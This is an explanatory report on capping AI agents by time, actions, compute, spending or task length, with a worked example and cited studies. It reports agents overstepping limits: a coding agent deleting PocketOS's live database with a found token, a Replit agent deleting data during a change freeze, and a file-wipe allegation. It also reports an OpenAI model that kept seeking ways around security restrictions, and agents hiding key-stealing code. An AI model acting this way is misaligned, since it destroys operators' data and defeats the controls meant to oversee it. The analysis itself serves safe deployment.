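# Capping AI agents by elapsed time, number of actions, compute or task length

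## What an AI agent does during a run, and what can be counted

An AI agent is software in which a language model uses tools to work towards a goal. It might search a folder of files, run a test, read the result, change a line of code and run the test again, without a person choosing the steps. A cap is a preset limit at which the agent must stop or wait for a person. Whoever deploys the agent can set the cap in minutes, actions, computation, money or task length, which is the time a skilled person would need to do the task.

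Caps of this kind are ordinary engineering practice. UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for the software that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to test models, gives two reasons for them: a model can get stuck on a task it can't realistically finish, and a command can hang indefinitely. *Budget*, a manual page from the software company Docker, describes caps on money, tokens and working time, all of them off unless the user sets them. Safety is another reason for caps, since an agent that goes wrong while nobody is watching can go on doing damage until something stops it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on how much freedom developers should give these systems, treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so that even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Setting a cap is one way for developers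 to decide how much autonomy an agent has.

### The loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and says the same cycle is at the core of every agent. A person types a request. The harness, the software around the model, combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends it all to the model. The model reads all of this text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and writes new tokens in reply. A model call is one such exchange, including everything the model reads and writes.

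The model's reply can be a final message to the person or a tool call, such as a request to run a command or open a file. A language model only produces text, so the harness carries out the tool call, adds the result to the end of the earlier text, and sends all of it back to the model. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness must resend the history each time. The text the model reads, called its context, therefore grows as the work goes on. When the context nears the maximum length the model can read, the harness usually replaces the older part with a summary.

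Anthropic's developer documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a request to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first model call, the model asks to run the tests, and three fail. On the second, it asks to read two files. On the third, it asks to edit one of them and rerun the tests, and they pass. On the fourth, it writes a closing message. The session takes four model calls and five tool calls, and a cap of two on either kind would have stopped the agent before it edited anything.

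Anthropic and UK AISI call each pass through this loop a turn. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the agent's final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's own usage varies. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its study of how people use its agents, measures a turn's length from when the agent starts working to when it stops. A policy that allows "50 turns" could therefore mean 50 passes through the loop or 50 whole assignments. "Model call" is the safer term for one pass. A run is the work an agent does from its start, or from the last human input, until it next stops.

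The definition of a run needs those two endpoints because an agent can exist for far longer than it works. *Long-running agents*, a guide from Cloudflare, which hosts such software, describes agents that last for weeks or months and wake only when a message or a scheduled alarm arrives. They may wait days for a human approval. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examines a day's records from three deployed agents, including some 35,000 sessions with a coding agent. In those records, the agents spent far more time idle than executing.

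The harness and sub-agents also matter for caps. The harness calls the model, handles its tool calls and can end the loop, so it is the natural place for a limit. Some engineers call it a scaffold, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that many of these words have no settled definition. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of the work. It has its own model and instructions, and it hands back a result. It can use tools and start further sub-agents, and several can work at the same time.

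### Four quantities

Elapsed time is clock time from the start of the run, but some limits count only the time spent working. UK AISI's software has one limit for clock time and another for working time, which excludes waits for a busy model, a retry or a person's approval. Docker's time limit counts only the periods in which the agents work because otherwise, Docker explains, a budget could expire during the user's coffee break. A ten-minute limit in one product may therefore allow a run that lasts an hour by the clock.

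The number of actions depends on what counts as an action. It could be a model call, a tool call, or an external action, which is a tool call that changes something outside the agent's workspace (the files and programs set aside for its use). Putting code on a live website or emailing a customer is external, while editing a private copy of the code is internal. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, shows why the outside world needs separate attention. A booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

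Not all external actions are irreversible, since people can often undo a change to a live record. In its study of agents in use, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that 0.8% looked irreversible. This figure is an estimate, because Anthropic's own model judged each call from the surrounding text.

Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform. People who run agents rarely see it directly; they see tokens and the bill, which providers calculate from tokens. A token budget is the total number of tokens an agent may read and write before the harness stops it. UK AISI's software can apply the budget to all tokens, only those the model writes, or a weighted mix of the two, and it has a separate limit in dollars.

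Human task length is the time a skilled person would need for a task, however long the agent takes. It is a property of the task, so it has a value before the run begins. A model's time horizon is the human task length at which researchers predict it will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Anthropic's study shows that this can differ greatly from elapsed time. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated the 50% time horizon of one Claude model at nearly 5 hours, while 99.9% of Claude Code runs ended within about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, because METR's measures how hard a task the model can do under test conditions, while the Claude Code figure measures how long agents actually ran, with users free to interrupt them.

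### An invented run

This table shows a fictional run, with round numbers for easy arithmetic, in which an agent repairs a company's ordering software. Its external actions are changes to the live system and messages to customers. It uses no sub-agents.

| Quantity | Value in the invented run |
|---|---|
| Human task length | 4 hours |
| Elapsed time | 30 minutes: 20 writing, 10 waiting for tools |
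| Model calls | 150 |
| Tool calls | 200, of which 40 are external actions |
| Tokens written | 90,000: 600 per model call, at 75 a second |
| Tokens read | 12.675 million |
| Price per million tokens | $4 read, $20 written |
| Cost | $52.50 |

At 75 tokens a second, the model produces 90,000 tokens in its 20 minutes of writing. The context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each call. Every call sends the whole history again, so the model reads an average of 84,500 tokens on each of the 150 calls. Reading costs $50.70 and writing costs $1.80. These figures leave out caching discounts, which providers give for text they have recently processed. They also leave out any savings from the harness shortening the context to a summary.

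Heavy reading is typical of coding agents. *CacheWise* (2026), a study of how to serve these agents efficiently, found that their ratio of tokens read to tokens written was about 21 times that of chatbots. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on a standard set of programming problems and found that the text the models read drove the cost, even with caching.

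The tools in the invented run are quick, though. Two hundred calls in ten minutes average three seconds each, while *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of records from coding agents, reports an average of 16.8 seconds. At that pace, the waiting alone would take 56 minutes if the calls ran one after another. But 70% of the Claude calls in those records finished in under a second, and the 4.9% that lasted more than a minute took up 92% of all the tool time. The invented run includes none of these slow calls.

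The run was also long by the standards of early 2026, when Anthropic put the median in Claude Code at around 45 seconds. The $52.50 cost comes from a single run, and a second attempt at the ordering software would probably cost a different amount. When Bai and colleagues gave the same agent the same problem four times, the attempt that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many.

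### Totals and rates, one agent and many, stops and pauses

A cap needs a number, a unit and a statement of whether it limits a total or a rate. The invented agent takes 40 external actions, so it stays within a total of 50 per run. But it would soon exceed a rate of one external action per minute, because it averages one every 45 seconds. A total limits how much the agent can do before it must stop, while a rate limits how much it can do in the time a person takes to notice and react. A rate limit alone lets a slow agent continue indefinitely.

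The cap must also specify whose activity counts. Suppose a company allows each agent $60, and the agent on the ordering software starts nine sub-agents. The run can spend $600 if each of the ten has its own allowance, but only $60 if they share one. Docker's rule is that they share one, because otherwise an agent could multiply its budget by starting more sub-agents. Anthropic's dollar cap also counts what sub-agents spend. The same choice arises for every other quantity, and at a larger scale when a company runs hundreds of unrelated agents, since a cap on each one puts no fixed limit on what they do together.

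When an agent reaches its limit, a hard stop ends the work, while a pause holds it until a person decides whether it should continue. Docker's software does both. If an agent uses up its budget, the run ends and the user must edit the settings to allow more. If it reaches the limit on passes through the loop, the software offers to continue. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes users in such arrangements by role, including approver and observer. A pause turns an observer into an approver at a preset point. Because a run lasts only until the next stop, a pause also ends the run, so whoever sets the cap must decide whether the count resets to zero after approval. If it does, a reviewer who approves nine continuations lets an agent with a limit of 40 external actions take 400.

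### Four tests for a quantity

Elapsed time, actions, compute and human task length each have to face the same four questions.

A quantity used for a cap should be measurable, so that two people with the same records get the same number, and get it in time to act on it. The invented run used 90,000 tokens, or 12.765 million if one includes what the model read, so even a quantity that a machine counts exactly needs a definition first.

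A cap can be enforced only if some part of the system outside the model's control can track the count and halt the work when the count reaches the cap. This must still work when the agent starts sub-agents, leaves a program running in the background or restarts after a crash.

The quantity a cap limits should track risk, so that a run with more of it can, other things equal, do more of the harm the cap exists to prevent. The ordering agent made 160 tool calls that stayed inside its workspace and 40 that touched something outside it. Any one of the 40 might matter more to the company than all the rest.

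A cap keeps its meaning as models get faster or better only if the same number still allows roughly the same amount of consequential work. A company may set a cap with one model in mind and leave it in place for the next, which might do the same repair in fewer minutes, with fewer calls, or with ten sub-agents in parallel.

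## Deciding what the cap has to prevent

A company that wants to cap the agent repairing its ordering software should first identify the harms it wants to prevent, because different harms grow with different quantities. The table lists five harms, with an example of each from the ordering software.

| Harm | Example | What it grows with |
|---|---|---|
| One disastrous action | The agent deletes the order database | None of the four quantities |
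| Errors that accumulate | Wrong messages reach more and more customers | External actions |
| A feat that needs long effort | The agent breaks into a supplier's network | Compute |
| A runaway bill | The agent retries a failing test all night | Spending |
| Work that outpaces the person watching | Changes go live faster than anyone can check them | External actions per minute of human attention |

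Elapsed time and human task length are missing from the last column. A longer run usually leaves room for more actions and tokens, so either measure can serve as a rough proxy for those, but the agent's actions cause the damage. A company with two of these worries may need a separate cap for each.

### One disastrous action

PocketOS sells booking software to car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its live database in nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and reports that it deleted the database with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. In Crane's account, quoted in the Australian Computer Society's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system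 for testing, when it ran into login details that didn't match. It deleted a storage volume to fix the problem. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and Crane says the project's settings included explicit safety rules.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the agent used the API, which carried it out immediately. Crane at first believed that three months of reservations were gone. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full.

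A cap of one external action would have allowed this deletion. A time limit would have helped only if it happened to expire before the agent reached the deletion, and a limit short enough to make that likely would also have stopped most useful work. An access token that covered only the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have made it easy to undo. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs as well.

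Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on changes. The freeze was in effect a cap of zero on changes to the live system, but declaring it was not enough to enforce it.

### Errors that accumulate

Most mistakes do less damage than deleting a database. The ordering agent might send a customer the wrong delivery date or set a price too low, and the total damage depends on how many such mistakes it makes before somebody notices. A cap on external actions helps by limiting that number, and a simple model shows roughly how much.

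Suppose that every external action has the same small chance, p, of doing harm, and that one action going wrong has no bearing on the next. Each action is then harmless with probability 1 − p, and N actions in a row are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one harmful act is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1 in 10,000, the 40 external actions in the invented run give a 0.4% chance of harm, and 1,000 actions give 9.5%. As long as the chance of harm is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of actions.

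Dividing the 1,000 actions into 25 runs of 40 still leaves a 9.5% chance of harm somewhere in those runs. The smaller cap helps because a person can check the work at each stop and find a mistake before later work builds on it. The company gains very little from the smaller cap if nobody checks.

The company also has to estimate p, and a clean record may be weak evidence that p is low. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no harm in 10,000 actions. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 harmless actions, or 750 runs like the invented one. These figures hold only if the company would notice the harm when it happened.

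Some actions carry far more risk than others. Suppose 39 of the ordering agent's 40 external actions each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing harm, while the other, a change to the payment system, has a 1 in 100 chance. The run's total risk is about 1%, nearly all of it from the payment change. If that change is among the first 20 actions, a cap of 20 barely reduces the risk. Requiring a person to approve the change would reduce it far more.

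Anthropic has published the broadest data on how much risk varies. In its study of agents in use, its model Claude scored nearly a million sampled tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant no consequences if something went wrong, and 10 meant that the call could cause substantial harm. Anthropic then averaged the scores within groups of similar calls. Sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy, while putting fixes into live web applications averaged 3.6 and 4.8. One group, in which agents hid code for stealing access keys inside ordinary-looking features, averaged 6.0 and 8.0, though Anthropic thinks that many of the apparent data thefts were tests.

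The vast majority of the calls were low-risk. Claude judged 0.8% of them, about 8,000 calls, to be irreversible. The ordering agent's share is probably higher, because it messages customers as part of its job and Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. The average rate would therefore mislead the company, since it implies only one or two irreversible calls among the agent's 200.

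The figures have other weaknesses. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the data behind Claude's scores, and Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions rather than as precise measurements. Claude also judged each call separately, so the data can't show whether the two-hundredth call in a run is more dangerous than the second.

The formula's other assumption, that errors are independent, fails when they have a common cause. Suppose that in one run in 1,000 the agent misreads its instructions, and each external action in that run has a 1 in 10 chance of doing harm, while all other runs are harmless. The average is still 1 in 10,000 per action, but the chance of any harm in a run of 40 actions is now about 0.1%, and raising the cap to 1,000 barely changes it. But the misread run would include about 4 harmful actions under the lower cap and about 100 under the higher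 one. With errors like these, a cap greatly limits the amount of harm but does little to reduce the chance that any occurs.

Agents' test results do show this kind of clustering. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of sets of repeated attempts at METR's tasks, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets would have come out that way. These are failures at whole tasks rather than harmful acts within a run, but they are a reason to distrust any calculation that treats an agent's mistakes as independent.

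A model with a fixed p does not describe an agent that does harm as part of a plan, because the agent chooses each action for what it contributes to the result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company's staff used a model that could work alone for very long periods, each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. A low cap might interrupt a plan that needs many external actions, but it would not stop one that needs only three.

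### Whether longer runs are riskier

The formula implies that a longer run is riskier only because it contains more actions. But the risk per action might rise or fall as the work goes on. Most of the relevant research measures task failure, which is different from harm. An agent can fail harmlessly by writing code that doesn't work, or finish its task by doing something its owner would have forbidden.

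Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need for the task. He was reinterpreting METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. If a task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one fails the whole task, the chance of success falls exponentially with length, as in radioactive decay. The agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of 4 hours would complete the 4-hour ordering repair half the time and an 8-hour job a quarter of the time.

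This is the accumulation formula with minutes of human work in place of actions and task failure in place of harm. It fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. It also predicted that the time horizon at 80% success would be 0.32 times the horizon at 50%. METR's ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, was about 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that fitted the data with a more flexible curve:

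chance of success = (1/2)^((T/H)^k)

T is the human task length, H is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how the risk of failure changes during the task. A k of 1 gives the constant risk of Ord's first paper, and a k below 1 means the risk falls as the task goes on. The estimated k is about 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 4-hour horizon, lowering k from 1 to 0.6 raises the predicted chance of completing an 8-hour task from 25% to 35%, but lowers the chance for a 1-hour task from 84% to 74%. A company that used the constant-risk version to choose short, supposedly safe tasks would overestimate the agent's chance of completing them. Ord adds that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time.

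Zhao argues that a curve of this kind can't show whether risk falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a 10% chance in each hour of an easy one. With equal numbers of both, 30% of attempts fail in the first hour. Most of those failures are on hard tasks, so the remaining attempts are mostly at easy ones. Only about 24% of them fail in the second hour, even though the risk within each task stayed constant.

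Repeated attempts at the same task can help to separate the two explanations, because they show how much tasks of equal length differ from one another. When Zhao applied this method to METR's public data, the results for five leading models in an earlier release were evidence against the risk falling during a task. In a later release, the result depended on how researchers had obtained the human times. The method also relies on assumptions that researchers can't check with the data, including that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. Whether the risk rises or falls during a task is therefore unsettled, and a company has no good grounds for relaxing a cap because an agent has worked for an hour without failing.

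Longer work may also change the kind of failure. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into consistent and inconsistent parts. An agent that misreads a date format on every attempt makes a consistent error, while one that gets a different thing wrong each time makes inconsistent errors. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The more a model reasoned or acted, the larger the inconsistent share of its errors.

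Hard questions take longer, so difficulty alone might explain that. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question or programming task at the median length. The longer attempts had similar average scores, but a clearly larger share of their errors was inconsistent, which suggests that their failures are harder to predict. But instructing a model to reason for longer improved scores and, in every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced the inconsistency. A tight limit on reasoning could therefore make an agent worse.

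Hägele and colleagues expect such failures in capable systems to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, testing before release will miss many of the errors that matter, and a limit on external actions becomes more valuable because it works even when nobody foresaw the error. But they tested models that are now well behind the best, and they scored coding agents on software tests rather than on the damage they did. They also warn that consistent errors could dominate if developers train capable models towards badly chosen goals.

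OpenAI's post addresses harm more directly, though it gives no rates and describes one company's experience with its own model. Earlier models tended to stop when a security restriction blocked them, whereas the long-running one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI paused access after seeing behaviour that its existing tests had missed. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, which would make risk rise during a run. Training the model to remember them helped, so the weakness is specific to particular models and may shrink in later ones. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

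### A feat that needs long effort

Breaking into a company's network usually takes many steps. An intruder has to find a weak machine, get into it, collect passwords and move on to other machines, with much trial and error. An agent that stops a third of the way through may have done little damage. The risk is therefore low when the agent can do only a little work, and rises once it can do enough to finish the break-in. This makes a cap more useful against break-ins than against a single deletion.

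A compute cap suits this kind of effort best because it counts failed attempts. An agent that completes an intrusion in only 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20, if the attempts are independent. The clustering in METR's results suggests that they aren't independent, so the chance could be much lower for a target that the agent can't break into. But one success is enough, and OpenAI's experience suggests that some models will keep trying.

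The other quantities are easier to get around than compute. Ten sub-agents can do ten hours of searching in one hour of elapsed time. An agent can also write and test attack code in its own workspace without taking any external actions, then carry out the attack with only a few. A compute cap covers all of this work if the sub-agents and repeated attempts share one budget.

However, the cap applies equally to an intrusion and to a long, legitimate repair. If a company sets the budget high enough for the repair, it also allows any intrusion that fits within the same budget.

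### A runaway bill

Spending is the simplest case because the quantity being capped is itself the harm. The company only needs to know how much it is willing to lose, so it doesn't have to estimate p.

It should still cap the money itself rather than something that usually rises with it. Doubling the invented run from 150 model calls to 300, with the context growing at the same pace, would multiply its cost by 3.7, from $52.50 to $195, because the model rereads the growing history on each call. A spending cap offers little protection against the other harms, though. The deletion at PocketOS took a single call to the cloud provider, so no sensible budget would have stopped it.

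### Work that outpaces the person watching

A person can prevent harm only by noticing it in time, so the useful measure is external actions per minute of a person's attention. In the invented run, the agent takes 40 external actions in 30 minutes, so a supervisor who watches throughout has about 1.3 to check each minute. She can keep up if each check takes half a minute. If she watches ten such agents, or watches one for only 3 of the 30 minutes, she has about 13 to check each minute.

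A cap on total actions doesn't limit how many the supervisor has to check per minute. If a faster model did the same repair in 10 minutes, its 40 external actions would still be under a limit of 50, but the supervisor would have to check 4 a minute instead of 1.3.

Anthropic's data suggest that people supervise agents less closely as the work gets more complex. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, since Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic attributes the drop partly to the difficulty of approving every step as the number of steps grows. Experienced users of Claude Code let the agent proceed without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with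 5%.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, and that what matters is whether a person is in a position to step in. Anthropic sells these agents and has an interest in that conclusion, but the limits of human attention support part of it, since a supervisor who has to approve 13 actions a minute will probably stop reading them.

Whether someone can step in also depends on how fast the agent acts. According to ICAEW, the accountancy body, Crane was monitoring the agent at PocketOS when it deleted the data and could do nothing about it. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported an allegation that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At a steady pace, a user who noticed after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,600 files. A single command can delete thousands of files, so a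 limit on actions per minute might count the whole loss as one action.

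## Capping elapsed time

To measure elapsed time, the company only needs to know when the run began. Two people with the same records get the same number, and neither has to decide what counts as an action or which tokens to include. A cap on elapsed time is also the easiest of the four to enforce, because a timer outside the agent can end the run without any information about what the agent is doing.

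Boxer's *Resource Limits*, a manual page for a tool that runs code in isolated containers, describes a timer that kills the container when time runs out, whatever is running inside. Valohai's *Time Limits*, from a platform for running computing jobs, describes one timer that limits a job's total duration and another that stops a job after a set period without output. The second can stop a job with a hung command long before the first runs out. A cap on external actions, by contrast, works only if the harness can detect every tool call and identify the external ones. A cap on tokens requires a count of all the model's input and output.

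A time limit is less useful if the agent can change it or if it covers only part of the run. *My Python Script Timed Out*, a help page for Gumloop's agent-building software, gives a limit of 300 seconds for Python scripts, which the agent can't change, and 60 seconds for shell commands, which it can. Each limit applies to a single tool call, so an agent could run 20 five-minute scripts, 100 minutes in total, without exceeding either. The example in UK AISI's manual limits the whole test to 15 minutes and each command to 3 minutes, so that one stuck command can't use up all the time.

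An outside timer may also stop the agent partway through a task. If it stops the ordering agent halfway through updating a price list, customers will see some old prices and some new ones. In UK AISI's experience, tests that hit a limit nearly always score as failures.

Telling the agent about the deadline may not help much. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models a timer they could check and three-quarters of their usual time to solve maths and science problems. GPT-5.1 finished between a third and a half of the problems in time, depending on the test, and on two of the three tests it checked the timer on only 8% of problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 checked it on every problem, yet finished only a third of the hardest maths problems in time. A small model that the researchers trained to manage its time met the deadline in slightly more than half of cases. Newer models may do better,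 but a company that sets a hard time limit should plan for half-finished work.

### Elapsed time and working time

Suppose the ordering agent must get a manager's approval before it changes the payment system. It asks after 15 minutes, and the manager takes 25 minutes to reply. The repair now takes 55 minutes, though the agent works for only 30 of them. A 30-minute cap on elapsed time would end the run while the manager was deciding. If the company raised the cap to an hour to allow for slow replies, the agent would have twice the time it needs whenever the manager replied at once.

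A cap on working time avoids this problem because it leaves out the manager's 25 minutes. UK AISI's software, Inspect, still counts the ten minutes the ordering agent spends waiting for its tools as work, because the tools are running on its behalf. When several things happen at once, Inspect generally treats the run as working if any model request or tool call is in progress, so the count continues if one sub-agent is waiting for approval while another is running a command.

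Working time is harder to measure because the software has to recognise every wait. Inspect can't detect some of the work done during a wait, such as by a program the agent left running in the background. That program could keep sending messages to customers throughout the 25-minute wait for the manager without adding to the working time. For some model providers, Inspect also can't separate successful requests from retries, so the same run may have a different working time with a different provider.

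Inspect's time limit interrupts the run, while its working limit takes effect only when the software checks it, for example when the agent calls the model. UK AISI warns that a run can last much longer than its working limit and advises users always to set a time limit too. Its example pairs 10 minutes of working time with 30 minutes by the clock. For the ordering agent, a working limit of 30 minutes and a clock limit of 90 would give a slow manager time to respond and still stop a forgotten background program.

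### How long agents run

Anthropic's study gives the best public figures on the length of runs. The median run in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds in the months before February 2026. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one run in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. A 30-minute cap would therefore have stopped fewer than one run in 1,000 in October and more than one in 1,000 in January.

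The 99.9th percentile then fell slightly. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering, reports that the figure rebounded with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. All these figures come from interactive sessions, so they don't measure how long agents run unattended.

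Anthropic calls duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy because several factors affect it in opposite directions. More capable models and sub-agents working in parallel can finish the same work sooner, while users' more ambitious tasks take longer. Anthropic can measure only the net effect. It notes that the longest runs lengthened smoothly, without a jump at each new model, which suggests that users' growing trust and product improvements played a part. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

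A company looking at its own records will have the same difficulty. If the ordering agent's runs shrink from 30 minutes to 20, the agent may be doing less work or doing the same work faster.

Some users already limit how long an agent runs by interrupting it, though this works only while they are watching. Anthropic examined 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code and found that 17% happened because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much.

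### The same cap with a faster agent

The ordering agent takes half an hour to do a job that would take a skilled person four hours, so it is eight times as fast. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the company serving the model and how the agent is set up. The comparison leaves out failures, where a stuck agent may keep running until it reaches a limit.

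METR attributes much of the difference to agents taking fewer actions. Agents can often write code in one attempt and have less to look up. In September 2025, METR's David Rein said on the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that agents took something like 10 to 50 actions on the longer tasks, with a lot of reasoning before each. Agents also write code faster than people do, and the effect on a time cap is easy to calculate.

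Ma and colleagues divide the duration of a run into the time the model spends writing and the time its tools take. Only the first part shrinks when the model writes faster, so:

elapsed time = writing time ÷ speed-up + tool time

The ordering agent spends 20 minutes of its repair writing and 10 minutes waiting for tools. If it wrote 2.5 times as fast, it would finish in 20 ÷ 2.5 + 10 = 18 minutes. A 30-minute cap would then allow 30 ÷ 18 = 1.67 repairs of the same size. Even if writing took no time, each repair would need 10 minutes for the tools, so the cap would allow at most three.

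The table applies this to one agent and to 16 sub-agents, each doing separate repairs. It spreads the actions evenly over each repair, so two-thirds of a repair counts as two-thirds of the work. The last column uses the constant-risk formula with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm per external action.

| Agents under a 30-minute cap | Minutes per repair | Repairs | Human task length | External actions | Chance of any harm |
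|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, at the original speed | 30 | 1 | 4 hours | 40 | 0.4% |
| One, writing 2.5 times as fast | 18 | 1.67 | 6.7 hours | 67 | 0.7% |
| One, writing instantly | 10 | 3 | 12 hours | 120 | 1.2% |
| Sixteen, writing 2.5 times as fast | 18 | 26.7 | 107 hours | 1,067 | 10% |

The speed-up alone raises the amount of work by two-thirds. The sub-agents multiply it by another 16, because a 30-minute cap doesn't limit how many agents can work at once.

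Slow tools make a time cap less sensitive to the model's speed. With the average tool time in *TraceLab*'s records, the ordering agent would wait 56 minutes for its tools instead of 10. The repair would then take 76 minutes with the original model and 64 with the faster one, only 16% less.

Ma and colleagues found a similar effect in models of six sizes playing text adventure games under a time limit. They delayed the game's replies by between zero and about 50 seconds. With no delay, a mid-sized model beat two larger ones in one of the games because its speed let it play more rounds. With the longest delay, all the models played about the same number of rounds, and the largest did best in every game. The experiment compared different models rather than one model at two speeds, but it supports the idea that a model's writing speed matters less when its tools are slow.

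The limit of three repairs is not safe to rely on, though, because it assumes that each repair always needs 10 minutes of tool time. Suppose a better model wrote 2.5 times as fast and needed half as many model calls and tool calls. For each repair, it would write for 4 minutes and wait 5 minutes for tools, so a 30-minute cap would allow 3.3 repairs. METR's explanation of why agents are fast makes this case realistic. The company could also speed up the tools by buying a faster computer or running tests in parallel.

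### Speeds that providers offer

Anthropic already offers a single setting that makes Claude Opus 5.5 produce up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second, at a higher price, according to its developer documentation page *Fast mode*. The model and its capabilities stay the same, so a company that reviews its caps only when it changes models could miss the increase in speed.

Eighteen minutes is the best case. Fast mode mainly speeds up the writing of each reply and does little to shorten the wait before the first token, which the invented run leaves out. If that wait were one second for each of the 150 model calls, it would add 2.5 minutes at either speed, and the faster repair would take 20.5 minutes. Fast mode also has its own usage limit, and developers can have their software return to standard speed when they reach it. The same repair might therefore take 18 minutes before the limit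 is reached and 30 minutes afterward.

The starting speed of 75 tokens a second is plausible, but public figures vary in quality. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Opus 4.7 Fast Mode Guide*, an article on a company blog, puts that older model at roughly 61 tokens a second. A time cap that is long enough for one provider can be too short for another. At 61 tokens a second, the ordering agent would need 25 minutes to write its 90,000 tokens and 35 minutes for the whole repair, so a 30-minute cap would stop it five minutes before it finished. With fast mode, it would finish in about 20 minutes.

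### A project with 64 agents

One well-documented project used many more than sixteen agents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. The work took 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 copies of Claude running at its peak and one engineer monitoring them. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

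Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an unreleased Anthropic model, so his account is not independent. However, *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's history by an outsider, kiriz, gives similar totals. It counts 6,755 commits (saved sets of changes to the code), while Sumner reports 6,778.

The Bun project suggests that the calculation for 16 sub-agents is too high as an average. At 2,000 working hours each, three engineers would do 6,000 hours of work in a year. The agents did that work in 264 hours of elapsed time, which is about 23 hours of human work per hour, or about 11 per 30 minutes. The calculation gives 107 hours of human work per 30 minutes, with a quarter as many agents.

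Part of the gap comes from checking. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections. Slow tools also contributed, since Sumner had left the computer's disk on a slow setting and a single search command could freeze it for minutes. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, or about 730 a second between them. The 16 sub-agents in the calculation would write about 1,330 a second, because the calculation assumes they never wait for one another.

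But a cap has to work during the busiest half-hour as well as the average one. The Bun agents made about 25 commits an hour on average, 695 in the busiest hour and 58 in the busiest minute. A 30-minute cap would have allowed nearly 350 commits at the busiest hour's rate, compared with 12 or 13 at the average rate. Commits vary in size, and these went to a separate copy of the code, which makes them more like the ordering agent's internal edits than its messages to customers. They still show how much activity in a fixed period can vary within one project.

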